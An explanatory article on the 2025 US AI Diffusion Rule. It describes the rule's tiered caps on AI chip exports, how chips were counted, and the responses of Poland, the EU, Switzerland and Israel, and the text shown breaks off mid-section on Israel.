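# How Allies, Gulf States and Industry Reacted to the 2025 US Tiered Limits on AI Chip Exports

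## What the January 2025 rule did and what second-tier status meant

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. "Diffusion" meant the spread of AI models, and of the chips that train them, beyond the United States. BIS sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners kept almost unrestricted access, countries under a US arms embargo (including China and Russia) remained barred, and all others formed a middle group subject to the caps. Governments in the middle group protested, as did Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft and their trade associations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the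 rule, and in November 2026 BIS removed most of it from the regulations.

### From controls on China to a worldwide licence

The chips at issue are the processors that developers link together by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. Export control officials focus on them because customs officers can count chips, whereas model designs are often public and anyone who has a finished model's file can copy it. A cluster of tens of thousands of processors is also easier to trace because it occupies a fixed site and uses a lot of electricity.

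BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the rule, traces the policy to October 2022, when BIS began to require a licence, meaning case-by-case government permission, for shipments of advanced computing chips to China. BIS argued that the Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips to design weapons, speed up battlefield decisions and run mass surveillance. The requirement also applied to some chips made outside the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad falls under US jurisdiction if US technology or software went into making it, or into the factory that made it, so Washington can regulate a processor built in Taiwan and shipped to a buyer in Dubai.

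A year later, BIS tightened the controls in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced its first set of performance thresholds with simpler ones. The rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China to a longer list of countries of concern, including the Gulf monarchies, and required a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer's parent company was based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Without this last change, a Chinese firm could have bought chips through a subsidiary in a third country. Most countries could still buy whatever chips they wanted.

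All of these controls rested on the view that even a small number of chips was dangerous in the wrong hands. The January 2025 rule also addressed a different concern, that buyers with whom Washington had no particular dispute might acquire very large numbers of chips. BIS called this a logical extension of the earlier policy, but it is also a much bigger claim because it covers every country. BIS now required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any destination, with exceptions for cases it considered safe. The licence requirement was new for buyers in Warsaw or New Delhi, while buyers in Riyadh had faced one since 2023 and only the cap was new to them.

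The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. The controls covered only models with unpublished weights trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that BIS associated with the next generation of systems. They exempted any model less capable than the best published one. The protests were overwhelmingly about chips, but the weight controls are relevant to the chip caps because BIS set those caps with models of that scale in mind.

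### The three tiers

The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain and four Nordic countries (Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland). The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS gave two tests for membership. The government needed measures against diversion (the passing of chips from an approved buyer to a forbidden one), and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI in ways that served US and allied security. The rule does not assess individual countries against either test, so an excluded government had to guess which one it had failed.

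A company in a first-tier country could buy chips without a licence once it had certified that it would not pass them on or rent them out for forbidden purposes. Its ultimate parent also had to be in a first-tier country, so a German subsidiary of an Emirati group could not use the exemption.

The third tier was the arms-embargoed countries (Country Group D:5 in the regulations) plus Macau. BIS kept its existing presumption that it should refuse any license application for exports to them.

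The second tier consisted of all destinations outside the other two groups. BIS neither named nor counted them. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, puts the number of capped countries at approximately 120, but a count based on UN membership gives a higher figure. The UN has 193 members. Excluding the United States, the 17 first-tier partners that belong to the UN (Taiwan does not), and the roughly two dozen states on the arms-embargoed list leaves about 150 countries in the second tier, or more if one counts territories that the export regulations treat as separate destinations.

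The countries in this large group had little in common. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from an Indian defence institute, points out that Singapore, a trusted security partner, ended up in the same category as Yemen. NATO members such as Poland were in it too. Second-tier status carried no accusation, but much of the anger came from grouping friendly governments with unfriendly ones under the same numerical limit.

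### How BIS counted chips

That number was in total processing performance, or TPP, a measure of raw computing power. To find a chip's TPP, take the peak number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI processor when BIS was drafting, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

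1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

An H100 performs half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, but the numbers are twice as long, so its total processing performance (TPP) is the same. The worldwide licence requirement began at 4,800 TPP for a single chip (lower for chips that pack their performance into a small area), and an H100 had more than three times that.

BIS allowed each second-tier country 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. In H100s that is

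790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

or roughly 50,000 chips, which is how the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet that accompanied the release, described the cap. BIS also let any single buyer take up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The same division gives about 1,700 chips.

These figures are in H100-equivalents because the cap was on computing power. A newer processor with twice the TPP used up twice as much of the allowance. A country that waited until 2027 to buy would have got the same computing power from far fewer chips.

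### Five ways to buy from the second tier

Most press coverage and objections focused on the figure of 50,000 chips, but that figure applied to only one of the ways a second-tier buyer could buy chips.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Charged to the country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | about 1,700 | No |
| Country allocation | 790 million per country, 2025–2027 | about 50,000 | Yes |
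| Allocation raised by agreement | up to 1.58 billion per country | about 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company per country | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user | No fixed amount; shares of the company's own total | – | No |

The small-order exception was for buyers such as universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. The buyer certified that it was within its annual limit, the seller sent BIS a copy, and neither had to wait for a licence. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, which was awkward in countries where distributors handle most hardware sales. BIS counted the limit against the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. Separate exceptions covered chips that were not designed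 or marketed for data centres, and chips passing through factories and warehouses on their way elsewhere.

Anything larger needed a licence and counted against the country's allocation. BIS would presume approval until the licences it had granted for a country added up to 790 million TPP, and after that its policy was to refuse. The allocation capped the installed stock over three years and did not renew annually. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count, and a chip that broke or left the country freed up its share. Applicants had to attach a real purchase order, which stopped companies from reserving quota they might never use. BIS set up a public dashboard on its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* page showing how much of each country's allocation it had licensed. Buyers without special status were competing with others in their country for the same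 allocation, and the dashboard let them see how much was left.

A government could double its country's allocation by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The White House described these arrangements as aligning the other country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States, so they went well beyond preventing smuggling. The regulations included a list for countries that had given such assurances, but it was empty when BIS published the rule.

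The two remaining routes were both forms of validated end user status, a standing approval for buyers that BIS has vetted in advance. BIS had opened the programme to data centres in October 2024, and the January rule split it in two. A national validated end user could come from anywhere outside the third tier and needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. A universal validated end user had to be headquartered in the United States or another first-tier country, but needed only one approval to build in most of the world. It could keep at most 25% of its AI computing power outside first-tier countries, and at most 7% in any single country outside that tier. If it was American, it also had to keep at least half in the United States.

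Under the national route, a single approved company could have held about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one second-tier country by 2027, more than six times what the country's unapproved buyers had to share. BIS set no limit on how many such companies a country could have. On paper, then, the 50,000-chip cap applied only to buyers Washington had not vetted, and their small orders did not count toward it.

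It is less clear whether the national route would have worked in practice, because two parts of the rule differed on what it required. In one passage, BIS wrote that it "may" seek assurances from a government before approving a national user in its territory. Under the detailed guidelines, companies from the second tier were eligible only if the two governments had an arrangement. On the stricter reading, a company whose government had no deal with Washington could not use this route, however good its security. If either government cancelled the arrangement, the company could lose its status. A data centre operator deciding whether to spend billions would probably have planned around the stricter reading.

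An approved operator also had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and pay an outside assessor to confirm this every year. It had to remove Chinese-made AI chips and advanced networking gear from its supply chain, vet its staff for past work with the Chinese state, and report the chips at each facility to BIS twice a year. National users also had to submit a list of current and potential customers and explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. The guidelines were detailed enough to cover guard patrols and ban windows in server rooms.

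### What the drafters were trying to do

Although the rule appeared very late in Biden's term, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, described it as the product of a broad interagency process, driven by concerns that would outlast the administration. BIS wrote that it had spent a year on the question with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. That work produced three arguments, some of which explain the caps better than others.

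The most familiar concern was diversion. BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required. A worldwide requirement would at least let BIS see where chips were going, and to whom. That is a sound reason to require licences and reporting, but a weaker reason to set the same cap for every country, because the risk of smuggling varies enormously between, say, Portugal and a regional trading hub. BIS itself acknowledged that the risk differed by destination. A cap does limit the losses through any one country, but 50,000 chips is still a large loss, and smugglers would have found it easier to use the small-order exception, which relied on buyers' own certificates.

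The caps make more sense as an answer to the second concern, that the training of the most advanced models would move abroad. BIS expected leading developers to build clusters many times larger than any existing one by the end of the decade. If they built those clusters wherever power and capital were cheapest, the weights of the most capable models would be stored there too, exposed to theft or to interference by the host government. So BIS estimated how large a cluster the best models would need in each quarter, and set the ceilings for national validated end users about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind. Dividing those ceilings by the H100's rating gives almost exactly 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and so on, which suggests that the drafters calculated in H100s. Even if approved companies had enough chips, they could not train a model above the 10^26 threshold outside the first tier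 without separate permission.

BIS wanted to delay the spread of the ability to make the most advanced models. Second-tier countries could still train models somewhat behind the best, and the rule placed no new restriction on using the best ones over the internet. BIS hoped the delay would give developers time to learn what each generation of models could do, and to build safeguards, before second-tier countries could train comparable ones. It accepted that this approach had drawbacks, since by its own account the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless trustworthy firms outside the United States could obtain chips in large quantities, and American developers might need to build abroad to stay ahead.

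However, the lag depended on BIS's forecast of three years of growth in training clusters, in an industry that had surprised most forecasters. BIS also declined to give any figures beyond 2027, which may have been as discouraging as the cap for a government planning power stations and data centres over a decade.

The third purpose was leverage. Countries badly wanted advanced chips, and US law covered nearly all of the good ones. BIS wrote that the country allocations would encourage buyers to qualify as validated end users, which meant accepting the security conditions. The offer to double a country's allocation gave governments a similar incentive. Seen this way, the default limit was deliberately low, so that a ministry or data centre company would rather negotiate than accept it. The rule's opponents immediately saw the weakness in this approach. The leverage would last only as long as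 buyers had no other source of chips, and it meant treating friendly governments, for the time being, as if their trustworthiness were in doubt.

### The life of the rule

BIS issued the regulation as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments, and gave exporters 120 days to comply. Exporters never had to comply, because two days before the deadline the new administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, citing both the burden on American companies and the damage to relations abroad.

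The Commerce Department had not yet legally rescinded the rule when news outlets such as Nextgov, in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), reported that it had. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes the May announcement as a press release about a planned rescission, which left companies to judge the risk of ignoring a regulation that was still law. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, a trade-compliance site, last checked on 26 August 2026 still contained the geographic shares for universal validated end users. The rule thus remained in the regulations for about eighteen months without anyone enforcing it.

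- **December 2024:** A draft leaks, with a list of favoured countries that differs from the final one.
- **13 January 2025:** BIS releases the rule, which takes effect the same day. The official text appears in the Federal Register on 15 January.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS announces that it will rescind and replace the rule, and tells its enforcement officials not to apply it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records.
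- **15 May 2025:** The date on which exporters were to begin complying, according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. Some security requirements had until 15 January 2026.
- **19 November 2026:** A new interim final rule on remote access to chips takes effect, by the account in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). With it BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, as Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, notes.

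## Poland, the other second-tier EU members and Switzerland

BIS placed ten of the European Union's 27 members in the first tier: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate that February, records that the other 17 went into the second. These were four older members (Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal) and the 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004: Poland, Hungary, Czechia, Slovakia, Slovenia, the three Baltic states, Romania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Malta. The division was close to the old one between western Europe and the communist east. NATO membership made no visible difference, since neutral Ireland got nearly free access to chips while 14 EU countries that belong to NATO did not.

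Poland objected the loudest. It had a particular reason to, because it had apparently been on the favoured list a few weeks earlier, though few people in Warsaw seem to have known this in January.

### The December draft

The evidence comes from Oracle, the American cloud company, which had seen a draft of the rule. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck (2024), mocked a club of 20 countries with privileged access to chips in a 19 December blog post, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, and listed the members in an endnote. The list included Poland and Switzerland, and the other 18 names match BIS's final list exactly.

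Glueck's endnote seems to be the only public source for the earlier list, and he was campaigning against the rule, but he is probably right. Poland's inclusion weakened his complaint that BIS was snubbing NATO members, so he had no obvious reason to invent it, and the other 18 names match the published list, which suggests that he copied from a real document. If so, BIS dropped the two countries in the three and a half weeks before publication. A map of the limits was already circulating on social media on 12 January. Two days later the Warsaw computer scientist Piotr Sankowski wrote that "the map" had turned out to be true, in posts reproduced by Notes from Poland (2025), an English-language news site.

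No US official appears to have explained the change in public, and US officials did not explain the final list in private either. Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior trade official at the European Commission, told MEPs on 19 February that the Commission had asked for an explanation and received none, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy*. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, wrote in a letter to parliament that US embassy staff could not say on 14 January which factors had kept Poland out of the first tier (Standerski, 2025).

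Krzysztof Szczucki, an MP from the opposition Law and Justice party, asked whether Washington had put Poland in the second tier because it had failed to pass a cybersecurity law excluding "high-risk suppliers" (in practice, chiefly Chinese makers of telecoms equipment). Standerski (2025) replied by listing Poland's cyber-defence teams and budgets but did not address the point about suppliers. Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, found the choice of countries "baffling". She suggested in a Euronews report, *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have* (Davies, 2025), that Washington might have passed over countries less advanced in AI.

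Neither theory easily explains the change from the December draft. Poland had no such law in December either, and its AI industry had not shrunk since then. A late objection from one of the agencies reviewing the text would fit the timing better, but that is a guess.

### What Warsaw said and what it asked for

The US decision embarrassed the Polish government because Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, had just told parliament that Poland would lead Europe in building "AI factories", the EU's name for publicly funded AI computing centres. On 15 January he called the decision incomprehensible, said that Washington should treat all EU countries alike, and asked the foreign minister to act urgently. He told reporters that the US administration "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity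 on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). His ministry complained that nobody had consulted it.

Polish politicians were nearly united against the decision but disagreed about who was to blame for it. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) collects and translates many of the reactions. President Andrzej Duda, a political rival of the government, said that Washington had excluded Poland from the countries it trusted most, to Poland's detriment. Krzysztof Paszyk, the development minister, described European allies as collateral damage in the contest with China. Jarosław Królewski, founder of the AI company Synerise, suggested that this "may be the greatest allied betrayal since World War II".

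Maciej Małecki, another MP from the opposition Law and Justice party, asked why ministers had not prevented the limits and accused them of letting Poland slide to the technological periphery of Europe. Standerski (2025) answered that Poland had long been a credible partner in cybersecurity, so the limits made no sense, and that the Polish embassy in Washington had been in touch with US authorities since the day of the announcement.

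His letter of 9 March describes what Polish officials did. After the meeting with embassy staff on 14 January, a deputy foreign minister met the US ambassador, who promised further talks. On 16 January officials from three ministries met Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, and told him that Washington should change its decision in Poland's favour. They said the decision was especially awkward while Poland held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council. The Americans mentioned a possible review but gave no details. Polish officials also raised the matter at the Commerce Department and with American companies at Davos.

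In these meetings they asked for a different classification. One MP, Aleksandra Uznańska-Wiśniewska, had asked the ministry about a more modest goal. She wanted to know what it had done to get the limit raised from 50,000 to 100,000 chips and whether it had prepared any controls to offer Washington as a guarantee. The rule offered governments a higher cap in return for such controls. Standerski answered the first question by listing his protests and named no controls. Warsaw may have judged that applying for the doubling would mean accepting its place in the second tier. BIS described how a government could raise its cap but never mentioned promotion to the favoured group, an omission that Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists among the drafters' mistakes.

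Talks with the new administration went better, at least in tone. Gawkowski brought up the limits with Vice President JD Vance at the AI summit in Paris in February. In March, Erling reported for Reuters that Standerski saw a "big chance" that Poland would move up to the first tier. The administration abandoned the tiers in May, so Poland never moved up.

### Would Poland have run out of chips?

Standerski said in January that Poland was using less than 10% of the limit and that the limit would not hold back Polish AI that year or the next. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, a note from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) put the country's stock at about 5,000 advanced chips, or 10% of the limit, mostly in universities and research centres.

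Even that comparison overstates how close Poland was to the cap. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count towards the allocation, so Poland had used none of it. Without any special status or agreement with Washington, it could have bought another 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, bringing its stock to about eleven times the existing level.

Poland's published spending plans were far too small to fill its chip allocation. In November 2024 the government had announced one billion zloty (€235 million) for AI, including a Polish language model. Nvidia does not publish prices, but a common estimate for an H100 at the time was about €30,000. At that price, the money would have bought fewer than 8,000 chips, and filling the allocation would have cost about €1.5 billion. The ministry also planned to spend around 200 million zloty in 2026 on turning the Poznań supercomputing centre and others into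 AI factories. That would have bought about 1,600 chips, which a single buyer could import in a year without a licence. Poland was putting about €10 million more into LUMI AI, a shared supercomputer in Finland, where the country allocation did not apply.

The institute's analysts judged the immediate consequences for Poland minor and thought 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective generative model. In the longer term, they expected the cap to prevent private Polish companies from building leading models, so Poland might have to import the most advanced ones. They also saw a threat to the government's digital strategy for 2035.

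That forecast depends on what would have happened after 2027, and BIS gave no figures for that period. Standerski's main practical complaint was this uncertainty. A ministry planning a public computing centre has to commit money years ahead, and a later administration could have moved countries between tiers. This seems a better argument than the size of the cap. It would also have applied to first-tier countries, though less strongly, because the rule did not guarantee any country's tier.

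The rule would also have hurt foreign investment in Poland. American cloud companies with universal validated end user status could have built data centers there without using up Poland's allocation, but with limits on the share of their chips they could place there and in second-tier countries overall. Microsoft reportedly bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the family that includes the H100) in 2024. If those had been its entire stock, it could have placed up to 7%, or about 34,000, in Poland, and up to 25%, or about 121,000, in all second-tier countries combined. Poland would have had to compete for those 121,000 with India, the Gulf states and the other second-tier countries. A company choosing between Warsaw and Berlin would have faced no such limit in Berlin. Polish diplomats raised the damage to the country's appeal to investors at their first meeting with the embassy.

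### Chips, status or trust

Writing in Small Wars Journal, an American China specialist and a Polish doctoral student read the anger as a matter of status and trust. They note that Poland supported a tough line on China and was buying American weapons on a very large scale, including F-35 fighters. Washington was willing to sell Poland its most sensitive military aircraft, but then put it in a group whose access to data centre hardware needed watching.

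The Polish industry's response suggests that its objection was mostly about status rather than chip supply. The Polish Information Processing Society (PTI) and other industry bodies wrote to the US embassy on 27 January 2025. In the Polish text, PTI's *List branzy ICT do ambasady USA* (2025), they conceded that the limits affected no current AI project. In the English text, PTI's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), they nevertheless called the classification a "serious blow" to Poles' belief that they were close allies of the United States, and asked for first-tier status as confirmation of the alliance.

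Still, first-tier status would have spared Polish buyers the need for licences and removed Poland's disadvantage in attracting data centres. Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, also told Davies that the new administration could use the caps as leverage, for example by refusing to raise a country's limit until it met its NATO spending commitments. Because Poland relied on American troops, its government was uncomfortable being in a group whose treatment was open to negotiation, regardless of how many chips it could buy.

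### Brussels and the single market

The European Commission responded on the day of the release with a *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. The two, commissioners for technology and for trade, said they were concerned about restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits also served American interests, and that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen also phoned Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. According to Standerski, Virkkunen told her that discrimination between member states was incompatible with the single market and that the EU expected first-tier treatment for all 27.

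The single-market argument starts from the free movement of goods. Once a product has cleared customs in one member state, it can move to any other without another customs check, so a dealer in Munich can treat Salzburg, in Austria, as part of its home market. But US export rules depend on the destination country, and BIS had set different rules for Germany and Austria. The US government also claims authority over American chips after they leave the country, so a sale between two foreign countries can need a US licence, just as a direct export can.

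Suppose the Munich dealer imports 5,000 H100s. It can sell them all to qualifying German buyers without a licence. If a data centre in Salzburg orders 3,000 of them, the order exceeds the annual small-order limit, so somebody must apply to BIS for a licence. Davies asked in her report who that would be. An approval counts against Austria's allocation, and once that is used up, the dealer must refuse a customer an hour or two away on the instructions of a foreign government. If it sells anyway, there is no customs check at the border to detect the shipment.

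The rule also divided the EU market by ownership. Because the exemption depended on where the parent company was based, a Polish-owned data centre in Frankfurt would have needed a licence and a German-owned one would not, even though both companies have the same rights under EU law. Investors would have had a reason to build in the ten favoured member states and to base their companies there too.

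This objection to the design is hard to answer, because BIS had drawn a line through a customs-free area and had no practical means of policing it. But the objection doesn't by itself justify putting every member state in the first tier, since BIS could also have treated them equally by moving Germany and France down. An American official worried about smuggling might even have preferred that, because chips that move freely inside the EU can leave it through whichever member state checks exports least carefully. The Commission therefore also had to persuade Washington that all 27 countries were safe. Carnegie's analysts judged the smuggling risk in the excluded European countries to be low and recommended putting the entire EU in the favoured group, along with Switzerland and Iceland.

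The split also divided the countries involved in the EU's own AI plans. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported that five of the nine supercomputers commissioned by a joint European programme were in second-tier countries (Luxembourg, Czechia, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal). Three more were on the way in Greece, Poland and Hungary, and Greece and Luxembourg were due to host two of the first AI factories. These machines used far fewer chips than the caps allowed, so the caps did not immediately threaten the programme. Holger Hoos, a German AI researcher who co-founded a European network of AI laboratories, worried more about the upgrades that an AI factory would need within about three years. He also said he could think of no reason to exempt Germany but not Luxembourg.

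Europe had one strong source of leverage because American chipmakers depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Hoos thought that using it might wreck ASML, and the Commission kept to diplomacy. In February the Commission collected written comments from member states and asked them to report their bilateral talks with Washington so that it could send a single response, according to *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025). MEPs debated the matter on 11 February. On 19 February Rubinacci told them that talks were on hold until the new administration had settled its AI policy.

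DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association in Brussels, repeated the complaint that the rule treated EU members and NATO allies unequally in its formal comment to BIS. The comment is dated 12 May, one day before BIS announced the rule's withdrawal (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025).

### The quieter governments

The Portuguese, Greek and Baltic governments seem to have left most of the public argument to Warsaw and Brussels. Wójtowicz and Zaręba mention criticism from several of the countries that joined after 2004, without naming them, and advise the second-tier members to campaign together. American companies also argued for some of these members. Microsoft named Greece, Poland and Switzerland in its appeal to the new administration, according to Polish Radio's *Microsoft urges U.S. to ease AI chip export restrictions for Poland* (2025). A Project Syndicate essay warned that Central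 and Eastern Europeans might look to China instead.

Portugal's relative silence is easy to understand, since it had little to lose at first. Hmaidi observed that it was not about to buy large data centres but might well want them in five years. The Baltic states' dependence on American protection against Russia would have given them a reason to complain discreetly, but there is no direct evidence that this explains their relative silence.

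### Switzerland

Switzerland is outside the EU, so it could not appeal to the single market in the same way. Guy Parmelin, the economics minister, began by asking in a newspaper interview whether the ranking reflected US security concerns or a wish to slow down development in Switzerland. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* quotes him alongside researchers and business leaders who feared for the country's universities and for American investment in Swiss laboratories.

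Switzerland had more advanced computing than Poland. Its Alps supercomputer, which opened in autumn 2024, ran on 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines a Hopper processor with a conventional one. The same number of H100s would have used a little over a fifth of the country allocation, but Alps opened before the count began. The national supercomputing centre said it had enough chips for now. It worried about an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, after the period for which BIS had set any cap.

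The most alarming Swiss figures came from CH++, an organisation that promotes science and technology. *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential* divided the country's three-year allocation into about 16,500 chips a year, and calculated that the 20 largest Swiss companies would use up 60% of one year's share if each bought 500. But those orders would not have counted against the allocation, because each was well below the small-order limit of about 1,700 chips. Swissinfo mistakenly reported the 16,500 as the total for all three years.

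Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI centre at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, made the same point about planning as Standerski. His colleagues were already estimating their needs for the next five years, but could not plan without knowing whether suppliers could fill their orders.

Switzerland then hired a lobbyist, which Poland apparently did not do. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs confirmed in April 2025 that the law firm Akin Gump was helping it seek full access to AI chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. By then the United States had also announced a 31% tariff on Swiss goods, a more urgent problem than chips, and the secretariat's director was in Washington for talks.

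### After the withdrawal

Poles argued over who deserved credit for the end of the rule. Karol Nawrocki, the presidential candidate backed by Law and Justice, had met President Trump at the start of May and said he had urged the White House to drop the rule. A partisan opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) backed him, quoting a National Security Council spokesman who said Nawrocki had conveyed the urgency of repeal. Gawkowski credited months of work by the government. Polish Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025) reports his claim alongside its Washington correspondent's view that the decision had nothing to do with Nawrocki's visit.

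Radosław Sikorski, the foreign minister, said that he too had raised the issue, with Secretary of State Marco Rubio, but now called it "a storm in a teacup". According to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*, he put the quota at five times Poland's needs. He had reason to play the issue down, with an election days away and a rival claiming a triumph, but his estimate was consistent with the government's figures from January.

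In August 2025 the EU got something close to the uniform treatment it had wanted. *EU to curb AI chip flows to China* (Bermingham, 2025) reports that a joint statement on trade with the United States included $40 billion of American AI chips for the EU. In return, the EU agreed to adopt US security standards to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern". The Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers* notes that Washington was still seeking control over where the chips ended up. BIS had wanted similar assurances from second-tier governments in exchange for a bigger quota. Washington made the August arrangement with the EU as a whole, so Poland and Germany came under the same terms.

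Access to American AI was still not secure. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a US developer, to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds. Virkkunen repeated, almost word for word, her January 2025 statement that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The order covered models rather than chips, and the department lifted the restrictions within weeks, but IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that MEPs questioned Europe's reliance on American AI at a hearing in July. In spring 2026, *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, had argued that the problem did not begin with Trump, since Washington had coordinated little with Europe on AI and security even under Biden.

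## Israel and India

Israel and India are close security partners of the United States, but neither has a treaty that obliges Washington to defend it. Neither belongs to NATO or the EU, so they could not complain, as Poland did, that Washington had divided an alliance or a single market. Neither had needed licences for AI chips under the 2023 controls that covered the Gulf monarchies. In January 2025 BIS put both in the second tier without giving reasons and allowed each 50,000 H100s over three years, or one chip for every 200 Israelis and one for every 29,000 Indians. Yet Israel's prime minister took the matter up in person, while the Indian government worked mostly out of public view.

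### Israel asks for a waiver

The first Israeli response came from the Knesset, whose subcommittee on AI held an emergency session on 15 January. *Israel moves swiftly to acquire AI chips before Biden export limits*, a report in CTech, the English edition of the business daily Calcalist, describes the session. Orit Farkash Hacohen, the subcommittee's chair and a former science minister, said the ranking reflected a lack of trust in Israel's security arrangements. She wanted the government to use the 120 days before the compliance date to plan how to improve the ranking.

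The subcommittee had met to discuss Israel's own decline in AI as well as the American limits, and several speakers blamed their government. Michael Eisenberg, a venture capitalist, accused the government of amateurism. Ariel Sobelman of the Institute for National Security Studies, a think tank in Tel Aviv, said Israel should treat the decision as a wake-up call even if Washington reversed it. But Uri Eliabayev, who founded an Israeli machine-learning community, asked the government to oppose the rule actively. The Chinese news agency Xinhua overstated the session by listing it, alongside Poland's complaint, as an official protest in a story carried by The Himalaya Times.

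The press was more alarmed than the officials. The day the rule was released, CTech's *Israel faces AI crisis under new US export regulations* warned that it could wipe out AI activity in Israel, and cited unnamed market sources who claimed that every AI processor would need separate approval. That claim was wrong because most Israeli orders were small enough for the small-order exception, as the lawyer Yair Geva explained a day later in Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?*. Ynet's *Left out of the future* treated the news mainly as proof that Israeli AI was worse than Israelis believed.

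In a mild statement to Globes, the Economy Ministry said it was working with industry on legislation that would meet American standards and so improve Israel's standing. In effect, the ministry accepted that Israel needed to make changes.

On 7 February, in Washington, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu directly asked Howard Lutnick, President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, to exempt Israel from the rule, according to two sources in Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025). Lutnick discussed the request but promised nothing. Three days later Netanyahu said of the Americans and the restrictions, "They plan doing it", but a senior administration official told Axios that Washington could not start making exceptions on national security. Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* predicted that the administration would want in return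 either a law against technology leaking to China or Israeli participation in a wider Middle East agreement.

Israel's supporters in the United States gave less help than one might expect. In February Globes found almost no critics of the decision apart from Nvidia and Senator Ted Cruz, whose quoted statement was about the lack of consultation with Congress and American companies. Oracle did complain that Israel now shared a category with Yemen. Deccan Herald's *US Republican senators ask Trump administration to reject Biden's AI chip rule* reports that in April a group of Republican senators asked the administration to reject the rule and named Israel as a partner excluded from the top tier. Their letter was mostly about the burden on American companies and the risk of losing customers.

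### What the cap would have cost Israel

Israel had an unusual grievance because, as The Jerusalem Post noted, Nvidia, Intel and AMD develop many of the restricted processors there. Nvidia has a large engineering workforce in Israel, and The Jewish Press (2025) reported that the company was investing $500 million in a server farm there. The rule would have made it harder for Nvidia's Israeli engineers to import processors for their own supercomputer. As an American company, though, Nvidia could have applied for universal validated end user status, and Globes expected it to get an exemption quickly.

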